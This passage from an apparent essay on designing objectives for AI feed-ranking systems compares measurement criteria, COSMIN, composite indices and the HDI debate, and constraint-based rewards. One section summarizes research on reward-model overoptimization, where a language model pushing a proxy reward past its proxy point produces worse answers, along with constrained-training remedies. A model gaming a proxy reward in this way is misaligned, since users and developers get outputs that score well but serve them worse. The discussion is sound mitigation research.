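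The shared error helps here because it is larger for the better measure. Provenzano found a similar tendency among 69 candidate measures in 262 past experiments at the retailer Zalando. In simulations based on those experiments, ranking the measures without correction put a pair in the right order 82% of the time. The strongest correction reduced this to 64%, while a mild correction that left the shared error alone raised it to 85%. But the shared error can also mislead. For example, sensational headlines may raise clicks and lower purchases, even though users who click more usually buy more. Provenzano therefore suggests that each company test its own data before deciding whether to correct.

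His archive also shows that a large number of experiments may reveal little. Only about 10% of the variation in observed effects on the outcome was real, compared with 98% or more in an earlier simulation study by other researchers. A few experiments had such large effects that, for the typical candidate, all 262 together provided about as much information as ten equally informative ones. Nobody has close to 262 feed experiments that measured trust, animosity and well-being together. For social-science constructs, designers will therefore have to work with a plausible range for the correlation, which is a good reason to use the threshold.

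### How health researchers choose outcome measures

Medical researchers have had a version of this problem for decades. If one arthritis drug trial measures pain, another stiffness and a third the number of swollen joints, the drugs are hard to compare. Researchers may also report whichever measure shows a benefit. Many fields now agree on a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that every trial on a condition should measure and report, though trials may add others.

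To create a core outcome set, organizers usually gather possible outcomes from earlier trials and interviews, then ask patients, clinicians and researchers to rate their importance. Participants see how others answered, rate the outcomes again, and settle the remaining disagreements at a meeting. Patients sometimes change the list. For example, the original core set for rheumatoid arthritis left out fatigue, and researchers added it only after patients told them how much it mattered.

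Only then do researchers choose an instrument for each outcome. COSMIN, the panel whose definition of responsiveness came up earlier, publishes a procedure for this. Reviewers collect the existing instruments and grade the evidence for each property as well as the result. They look first at content validity, because a very precise questionnaire is no help if it asks about the wrong thing. They then sort the instruments into three groups:

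- They recommend an instrument if there is evidence that its content validity is sufficient, and at least weak evidence that its questions are consistent with one another.
- They advise against an instrument if strong evidence shows that any of its properties is insufficient.
- They treat the rest as promising but in need of more research.

Much of this would work for AI objectives. Designers could decide, with users' help, what a feed should improve before they discuss scales. Platforms could also agree on a core set of outcomes to report after every major change to a ranking algorithm, which would make it harder to publish only flattering results. COSMIN also keeps poor results separate from missing ones, which matters a lot when most of the evidence is missing.

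COSMIN's procedure, however, treats a measure only as a record of what happened. It has no test for resistance to optimization, because a drug in a trial doesn't adjust itself to raise the questionnaire score. Patients and doctors also tend to agree that they want relief from the disease, whereas supporters of opposing parties may disagree about what a political feed should achieve, even after several rounds of ratings.

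### Six candidates for a social feed

The table applies the eight criteria to six constructs that a social media platform might consider. "Shown" means the evidence mostly supports the construct on that criterion. "Disputed" means the evidence conflicts, is weak or counts against the construct, and "unknown" means there is hardly any evidence. For polarization, support for violence and incivility, "better" in the last row means less of the construct.

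| Criterion | Affective polarization | Support for partisan violence | General social trust | Life satisfaction | Incivility | Approval across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score measures the construct | Shown | Disputed | Shown | Shown | Disputed | Disputed |
| Changing it changes what people care about | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Shown | Disputed | Unknown |
| A feed can change it detectably | Shown | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown | Shown | Shown |
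| Scholars agree on it | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Shown | Disputed | Unknown |
| Raters score posts consistently | Shown | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown |
| Those affected accept it | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown |
| The score survives optimization | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Disputed |
| It keeps getting better, or the turning point is known | Disputed | Shown | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown |

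Some of these marks are judgement calls. In the first row, the marks for the first four constructs refer to surveys of people, not to scores for posts. Support for violence is marked "disputed" there because Westwood and colleagues argued in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive respondents inflate estimates of it. Life satisfaction is marked "shown" in the second row because many people value it for itself, so it needs no further link to an outcome. The mark for trust in the third row is based on a small rise that Stray and colleagues found in a secondary outcome. Trust researchers mostly use the same question but disagree about how broadly people in different countries interpret "most people".

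Incivility and approval across groups do well in the third row partly because they describe posts. A ranking formula can remove uncivil posts from a feed directly, but it can raise life satisfaction only by affecting people. Constructs that describe posts are therefore easier to optimize, but that isn't evidence that optimizing them benefits users.

Incivility has the most disputed cells and no unknown ones, largely because researchers have studied automated toxicity scores for so long. For example, they know that the scores tend to be high for some dialects, and in 2017 a team at the University of Washington showed that small misspellings could lower them sharply. Approval across groups has five unknown cells and may have as many faults as incivility, but nobody has looked for them.

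### Minimum standards or a weighted total

One way to choose is to set a minimum standard for each criterion and reject any construct that misses one. The argument for this is that strength on one criterion can't make up for failure on another. If changing a construct has no effect on anything people care about, it doesn't help that raters score it consistently. The usefulness formula works similarly because it multiplies its factors. A measure with a correlation of 0.1 and a real share of 0.98 has a usefulness of 0.10, while one with 0.5 for both has a usefulness of 0.35. Averaging the two properties would rank the first measure higher, at 0.54 against 0.50.

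Schirmer and colleagues took this approach when choosing a measure of how well recommendations match a user's taste for popular or obscure items. They required a measure to capture the direction of a mismatch, small differences, and the spread of a user's tastes. Two existing measures met the first two requirements but compared only averages, so they could rate a playlist of moderately popular songs as a perfect match for someone who listened half to hits and half to very obscure songs. No existing measure met all three requirements, so the team built a new one.

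No candidate in the table is marked "shown" for every criterion. A platform that rejected them all for that reason would probably keep ranking posts by predicted clicks and replies, which might do worse on several of the same criteria, so a fair test has to include the current objective. Cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary, since a construct that just misses a standard is hardly different from one that just meets it.

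The alternative is to give each candidate points on every criterion and choose the highest weighted total. This always produces a winner and uses more of the information than a pass-or-fail judgment. Designers also have to state how much each criterion matters. But the total can depend heavily on seemingly minor scoring choices. Even if all criteria have equal weight and each "shown" earns one point, designers still have to decide how many points "disputed" and "unknown" earn.

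| Candidate | Total if unknown = 0.5 and disputed = 0 | Total if disputed = 0.5 and unknown = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 5 | 3.5 |
| Affective polarization | 3.5 | 5 |
| Approval across groups | 3.5 | 2 |
| General social trust | 3 | 2.5 |
| Support for partisan violence | 2.5 | 3 |
| Incivility | 1 | 4.5 |

The first scoring does not mark constructs down for being untested, and it ranks incivility last. The second counts any evidence, even conflicting evidence, as better than none, and ranks incivility second. Both are defensible, so a team that already had a favourite could choose whichever scoring ranked it higher, and the result would still look objective.

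A weighted total can also hide a serious fault behind good results. If a judge wrongly demotes one group's posts, high marks for scholarly agreement don't make up for it. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted objected to complicated indices on practical grounds, because decision-makers want to know why a number changed and stop trusting one that nobody can explain.

Zito and colleagues' notion of Pareto optimality doesn't require designers to weight the criteria. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Designers can drop a dominated candidate whatever weights they prefer. If they count "disputed" and "unknown" as equally bad, affective polarization dominates trust, incivility and approval across groups. That leaves affective polarization, life satisfaction and support for partisan violence, and designers can't use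 the rule to choose among them. The rule also excludes incivility, which might still be worth limiting.

All three methods are meant to select a single construct, but a platform can use several in different ways, and each use has its own requirements. It makes more sense to set a few strict standards for each use and, as COSMIN does, to treat missing evidence as a reason for a limited trial instead of rejection. Designers can then weigh the remaining criteria openly for the candidates that pass.

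### A job for each candidate

A construct used as a target must meet the strictest requirements. To rank posts by it, someone must be able to score them consistently, and the score has to keep its meaning once people start writing posts to score well. A constraint also needs a post score, but the system isn't rewarded for pushing that score past the limit. A monitor doesn't need a post score, but it should be valid and important, and the platform must be able to survey enough people to notice harm.

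| Candidate | Job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | Target, through a post score for partisan animosity | Feeds have changed it in field experiments, and judges score such posts fairly consistently |
| Approval across groups | Target, in a limited trial | One side's votes can't easily fake it, but nobody has shown that it helps |
| Incivility | Constraint | It is easy to reduce, but the scores are too shallow and error-prone to optimize |
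| Support for partisan violence | Monitor | It is too rare in posts to guide a ranking and too serious to ignore |
| General social trust | Monitor | The right level depends on how trustworthy people are |
| Life satisfaction | Monitor | People care about it directly, but a feed probably changes it very little |

The main reason to choose affective polarization as a target is that the alternatives have even less supporting evidence. The ranking would use each post's score, and a survey of how people feel about the other party's voters would test whether the ranking works.

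Approval across groups deserves a trial because it uses a different kind of evidence, ratings from people on both sides. A writer can't raise those ratings just by adopting a friendlier tone, as she might with a language-model judge. Stray and colleagues' version, which used a model's predictions instead, had no clear effect on polarization. A trial with real ratings would test the idea better, although it would cover only posts that enough people from each side had rated.

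For incivility, the platform could require the new feed to show no more uncivil posts than the old one, according to the same judge. A judge that is slightly too strict with everyone would do little harm, because its error would affect both feeds. Errors that affect only one dialect would not cancel if the new feed showed more posts in that dialect, so the platform would have to check the limit separately for each dialect group.

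For each monitor, the platform has to survey enough people to detect any worsening that would make it withdraw the feed. A large platform could do this for support for partisan violence, but the discussion site, with 2,000 answers a month, could not. If the site's survey found no worsening, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

A construct's role can change with the setting. General trust is only a monitor on a political feed, but trust is a reasonable target on the discussion site because the site's version is narrower and the owners can check it against exchanges and fraud reports.

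Monitoring also has to continue for a long time. According to Sigerson and colleagues, short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, but one exception is changing how a platform judges the quality of content, which is close to what any of these objectives would do. Facebook once removed several quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users. The largest effects came from removing the signals that demoted clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, the users in this group were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

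## Combining several constructs: a single index or constraints

A platform that uses several constructs will eventually face a change that improves one score and worsens another. Suppose the owners of the discussion site have tested three feeds. They measured how useful users find each feed and how much those users trust one another, and rescaled both scores from 0 to 1.

| Feed | Usefulness | Trust |
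|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.72 |

None of the feeds dominates another, so the choice depends on how much usefulness the owners would give up for more trust. Every rule for combining the scores sets this tradeoff, even if nobody has stated it.

### Four rules for the same three feeds

The simplest composite index is a weighted sum:

index = w × usefulness + (1 − w) × trust.

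With equal weights, A scores 0.550, C scores 0.535 and B scores 0.525. Jia and colleagues scored each post by adding up eight equally weighted variables, while Piccardi and colleagues' four-of-eight rule set a limit on a count.

A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the root:

index = √(usefulness × trust).

B now ranks first with 0.52, ahead of C with 0.50 and A with 0.42, because a low score on either construct lowers the product.

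With strict priority, also called lexicographic order, the owners compare feeds on the construct that matters most to them and use the other only to break ties. They could also set a constraint, such as a trust score of at least 0.6, and choose the most useful feed that meets it. The table shows how much usefulness the owners would give up under each rule for an extra 0.01 of trust.

| Rule | Value of an extra 0.01 of trust | Choice |
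|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Always 0.01 of usefulness | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.045 of usefulness at feed A, but only 0.005 at feed C | B |
| Strict priority for trust | More than any amount of usefulness | C |
| Trust of at least 0.6, then usefulness | Any amount below the limit, nothing above it | C |

Strict priority is the most extreme of these rules. Korinek and Balwit note that no utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning each a single number, can represent such preferences. With only three feeds, a large enough weight on trust would produce the same choice, but no fixed weight does so when scores can take any value. The lower-priority construct would also rarely affect the choice, because measured scores almost never tie exactly.

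Treating small differences as ties can also make the ranking circular. Suppose the owners ignore differences in trust of less than 0.05, and three other feeds score 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 on trust but 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on usefulness. The 0.50 feed beats the 0.54 feed because it is more useful, and the 0.54 feed beats the 0.58 feed for the same reason. But the 0.58 feed beats the 0.50 feed on trust, so no feed ranks first.

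### Why no weights select B

The owners might expect to reach B by adjusting the weights, since it lies between the other two feeds. They can't. If w is the weight on usefulness, the three totals are

A = 0.20 + 0.70w

B = 0.50 + 0.05w

C = 0.72 − 0.37w.

A beats B whenever w is above 0.46, and C beats B whenever w is below 0.52. These ranges overlap, so at least one of A and C beats B at every value of w. On a graph, B's trust score of 0.50 lies just below the straight line from A to C, which is at 0.53 for B's level of usefulness. A weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the available options.

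This may be a point in favour of weights. If the owners showed A to 36% of users and C to the rest, average usefulness would be 0.55, the same as B's, and average trust would be 0.53, slightly higher than B's. Someone who cares only about averages should prefer that mixture. But the users shown A would have a feed with a trust score of 0.20. If the owners want every user to have a reasonable level of both goods, B is the better choice, and they need a geometric mean or a limit of about 0.5 to select it.

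### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, is the subject of a well-documented dispute over how to combine constructs. It combines life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of average income, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The UNDP took their ordinary average until 2010, then switched to a geometric mean so that a country could no longer offset poor health with higher income at a constant rate.

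In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) estimated the value of life implied by the new formula by calculating how much extra income would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was $0.51 per person per year for Zimbabwe and about $9,000 for the richest countries, over 17,000 times as much, although their incomes were only 460 times higher. A policy that shortened Zimbabwean lives by a year and raised average annual income by 52 cents would therefore have increased Zimbabwe's index.

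The figure follows from the formula. In the new index,

value of a year = income × ln(income / lowest income) / (life expectancy − 20).

Zimbabwe's average income was $176 and its life expectancy was about 47. The UNDP had set the bottom of the income scale at $163, the lowest figure on record. The logarithm of the ratio of $176 to $163 is only 0.077, so the index valued an extra year of life expectancy at about 50 cents. With an ordinary average and the same scales, a year would have been worth about 10% of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. Under the geometric mean, Zimbabwe's income score was so low that improvements in anything else barely raised the index. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country through health alone.

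Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP's report office, replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that Ravallion had misread the index. He argued that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to lead lives they value, rather than their welfare. Extra income adds so little to capabilities in rich countries that a year of life looks enormously valuable by comparison. He also defended the change on the grounds that a country should presumably put more emphasis on health after an HIV epidemic than before, and under the old formula it had no reason to.

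Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that the old formula was flawed on this point, but argued that a trade-off is the ratio of two marginal weights, so any composite index has one whatever its makers call it. I see no way around this for an AI objective either, since a system that optimizes an index will make every exchange the formula rewards. Ravallion preferred the Chakravarty index, which also gives more credit for improving a low score. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that this index had more sensible trade-offs but ranked countries less sensibly.

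Anand objected on ethical grounds that an extra year of life should count equally everywhere, and recommended returning to the ordinary average. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, disagreed, arguing that the year adds more to a rich country's score because anyone would rather live it in good conditions than in bad ones. In Fleurbaey's view, the case for helping poor countries first comes from how badly off they are, and belongs in a separate step that combines countries' scores and gives priority to the lowest. This is a good answer if someone carries out that step, but Fleurbaey acknowledges that the UNDP publishes only the list of countries.

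Anand and Fleurbaey both saw that the geometric mean depends heavily on where zero is. In Anand's example, a country scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Raising the 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the geometric mean at 0, while the ordinary average rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Fleurbaey advises putting zero at a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters. The site's trust score has no such level. If the owners added 0.28 to every trust score, which would give C a perfect 1, A would have the highest geometric mean instead of B. The same shift would not change the ranking by weighted sum, because every feed's sum would rise equally.

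The old and new HDI formulas rank countries almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.99. That is reassuring for a published league table but much less so for an AI objective, because a system in training changes its behaviour in small steps, and the exchange rate between the index's components at its current position determines which steps raise its score.

### Testing how much the weights matter

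The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) calls weights "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. Equal weights are value judgements too. If an index contains five measures of trust and one of usefulness, weighting all six equally gives trust five-sixths of the total weight.

The handbook shows how much the weighting method can affect countries' ranks, using an index of technological achievement with eight indicators and 23 countries. The table gives some countries' ranks under four weighting methods. Factor analysis derives the weights from correlations in the data. In budget allocation, experts divide 100 points among the indicators, and in pairwise comparison they judge two indicators at a time.

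| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Budget allocation | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| South Korea | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 13 | 16 |

Changing the weights changes South Korea's position but not Finland's. The handbook recommends recalculating an index many times with different components, rescaling methods, weights and formulas, and then reporting each country's range of ranks.

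The discussion site would fail even a simple version of this test. A ranks first with equal weights, but C ranks first if the weight on usefulness drops below 0.486. Nobody could seriously defend a weight of 50% over one of 48%, so the owners should not claim that the index determined their choice of A.

The handbook also warns that people often treat weights as measures of importance, although in a sum or a geometric mean they work as exchange rates between constructs. A user who says that trust is "twice as important" as usefulness hasn't said how much usefulness she would give up for a 0.1 gain in trust. The owners would learn more by showing her pairs of feeds and asking which she prefers.

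### When a limit is equivalent to a weight

Limits seem to avoid exchange rates, but under some conditions each limit has an equivalent weight. Suppose the owners can adjust the feed smoothly, and the best feeds they can build satisfy

usefulness² + trust² = 1.

If they require a trust score of at least 0.6, the most useful feed scores 0.8 on usefulness. Raising the limit to 0.61 would cost about 0.0075 of usefulness, or 0.75 for each unit of trust. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the constraint. If the owners dropped the limit and maximized

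usefulness + 0.75 × trust

instead, they would arrive at the same feed. Someone who insists on a minimum level of trust has therefore accepted a price for it, and the price is zero if the best feed would have met the limit anyway.

The equivalence fails when the set of options is not convex, as with the three original feeds. Setting a minimum of 0.5 on trust selects B, but no weight does. This matters for training because developers often enforce a limit by automatically raising a weight when the score is too low and lowering it when the score is comfortably above the limit. On the three feeds, that procedure would alternate between A and C and never settle on B.

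Measurement error also affects a single index and a constraint differently. Random error that is as likely to be positive as negative doesn't change the expected value of a weighted sum, so the best choice stays the same. But if a feed's measured score is exactly at a limit, there is about an even chance that its true score is below it. If the error in the trust score has a standard deviation of 0.05, the owners would have to aim for a measured score of about 0.68 to be 95% confident that the true score is at least 0.6, and usefulness would fall from 0.80 to 0.73.

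The largest differences appear when conditions change. Suppose a wave of fraud reduces the trust that any feed can achieve by 30%.

| Rule set before the fraud | Usefulness afterwards | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.75 on trust | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Trust of at least 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The fixed weight leads the system to stop pursuing trust because doing so now requires a larger sacrifice on other goals, whereas the limit makes it protect trust even at more than three times the original sacrifice. Neither response is obviously right. If the fraud reduced achievable trust by more than 40%, no feed would meet the limit, so the owners need to decide in advance what the system should do in that case.

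### Limits on rewards for language models

Developers who train a chatbot on several rewards at once usually add them up with fixed weights. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues found that each reward in such a sum had a "proxy point", a level beyond which raising it made the answers worse by the evaluation they cared about. These points depended on how strongly the rewards were correlated, so developers can't reliably find each one by studying its reward alone.

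The remedy was to treat the proxy points, the levels beyond which each reward stops measuring quality, as constraints. The weights change during training so that a reward loses influence once it reaches its proxy point. This resembles a target range for a construct that can go too high, except that quality itself never becomes harmful.

To find a proxy point, developers need a better measure for comparison. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the set-up that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and researchers train smaller reward models to imitate it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts Moskovitz and colleagues' method to this setting. The researchers first trained a model to maximize a learned reward without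 restraint and plotted the gold model's scores to find the proxy point. In the constrained version, the target was to stay as close as possible to the model's original behaviour, with the constraint that it reach that level of reward.

A developer could do the same with a codebook score for trust, using surveys of readers in place of the gold model. That would be expensive, because the developer could find the proxy point only by testing at several levels of optimization pressure, and would have to measure it again whenever the judge or the other rewards changed. Soft limits written into a prompt, as in the YouTube sidebar study, would be cheaper.

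### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) combines far more constructs. Its Flourishing AI Benchmark scores language models on character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some of its 1,229 questions have correct answers, while others ask for advice, and LLM judges score the models' responses to those against a rubric.

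Each dimension's score has three parts: the share of factual questions a model gets right, the quality of its advice on that dimension, and how well its advice on other subjects serves that dimension. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of the three parts, then of the seven dimension scores. Hilliard and colleagues chose this method so that strength in one area could not hide weakness in another.

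The geometric mean penalizes uneven scores only slightly here. The best of the 28 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 overall, with 88 on finances and 43 on faith. An ordinary average of its seven scores would be 73. A geometric mean drops sharply when one score is near zero, but only a little when one score is half as high as the others.

Using a geometric mean has a larger effect within dimensions, where some scores are close to zero. GPT-4o mini scored 85 for its advice on character but got only 6% of the factual questions right, which reduced its character score to 34. Those questions come from a widely used test that normally offers four answers, so guessing would get about 25%. A score of 6% therefore suggests a problem with the format or the scoring more than with the model's character. If the model had got 25%, its character score would have been about 55. A geometric mean gives the most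 influence to the lowest component, which is risky if that component is also the worst measured.

The rubric for advice adds points for good features and subtracts 100 for promoting harmful behaviour, which is more than all the good features can earn. It then raises any negative total to zero, so an answer that promotes harmful behaviour always scores zero. But the benchmark averages scores across answers, so one harmful answer in a hundred lowers the average by at most a point. Anyone who wants to rule out harmful advice needs a separate limit on how often it occurs.

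The choice of dimensions also affects the result. Five come from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who selected things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake, and a sixth, financial stability, comes from an extended version of his measure. He regarded religious community as a path to flourishing, not a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith because research by the Barna Group linked it to flourishing more broadly. Without the faith dimension, o3 would have scored 78. Because models do poorly on faith, a one-point improvement there raises the geometric mean about as much as a two-point improvement on finances. Many religious users might accept that weighting, but most other users probably wouldn't.

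Hilliard and colleagues set a score of 90 as the threshold for strong alignment, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary, and no model reached it. The scores rate the models' answers, so they can't show whether people who use these models flourish.

### Choosing a rule, and who should set the numbers

A weighted sum is the easiest to explain and suits small adjustments between goods that can reasonably replace one another. A geometric mean is better when people need some of everything, as long as zero has a clear meaning and no component is badly measured. Strict priority makes sense mainly for yes-or-no requirements, such as obeying the law, where ties are common.

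Limits work best when people can justify a particular level, or when a score is good enough to detect problems but not to optimize. They are a poor choice when the level is arbitrary and meeting it could require giving up much more of the other goals. The system's owners can combine limits with a single index, for example by requiring a trust score of at least 0.5 and then maximizing a weighted sum of usefulness and trust.

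The OECD handbook proposes that specialists weight the indicators within their field and that ordinary voters weight economic, social and environmental goals against one another. It also advises against asking anyone to divide points among more than about ten or twelve indicators, because people become inconsistent.

A platform's owners lose activity when they adopt a limit, while much of the benefit goes to other people. That is a reason to let users or regulators set the limits that protect third parties. Limits are also easier to discuss in public than weights. Few people have a view on whether a coefficient should be 0.4 or 0.6, but a panel of users can debate whether a new feed may show more insults than the old one.

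The panel should still see how much usefulness the feed loses when the minimum trust score rises. The owners could report that raising the minimum from 0.60 to 0.61 would make the feed 0.0075 less useful, then ask whether the panel wants the increase. They should ask again when this trade-off changes substantially. Even the HDI is open to revision after more than three decades. The International Science Council's *Rethinking measurement of Human Development* (2025), from a joint project with the UNDP's report office, asks whether the index still reflects the world people live in.
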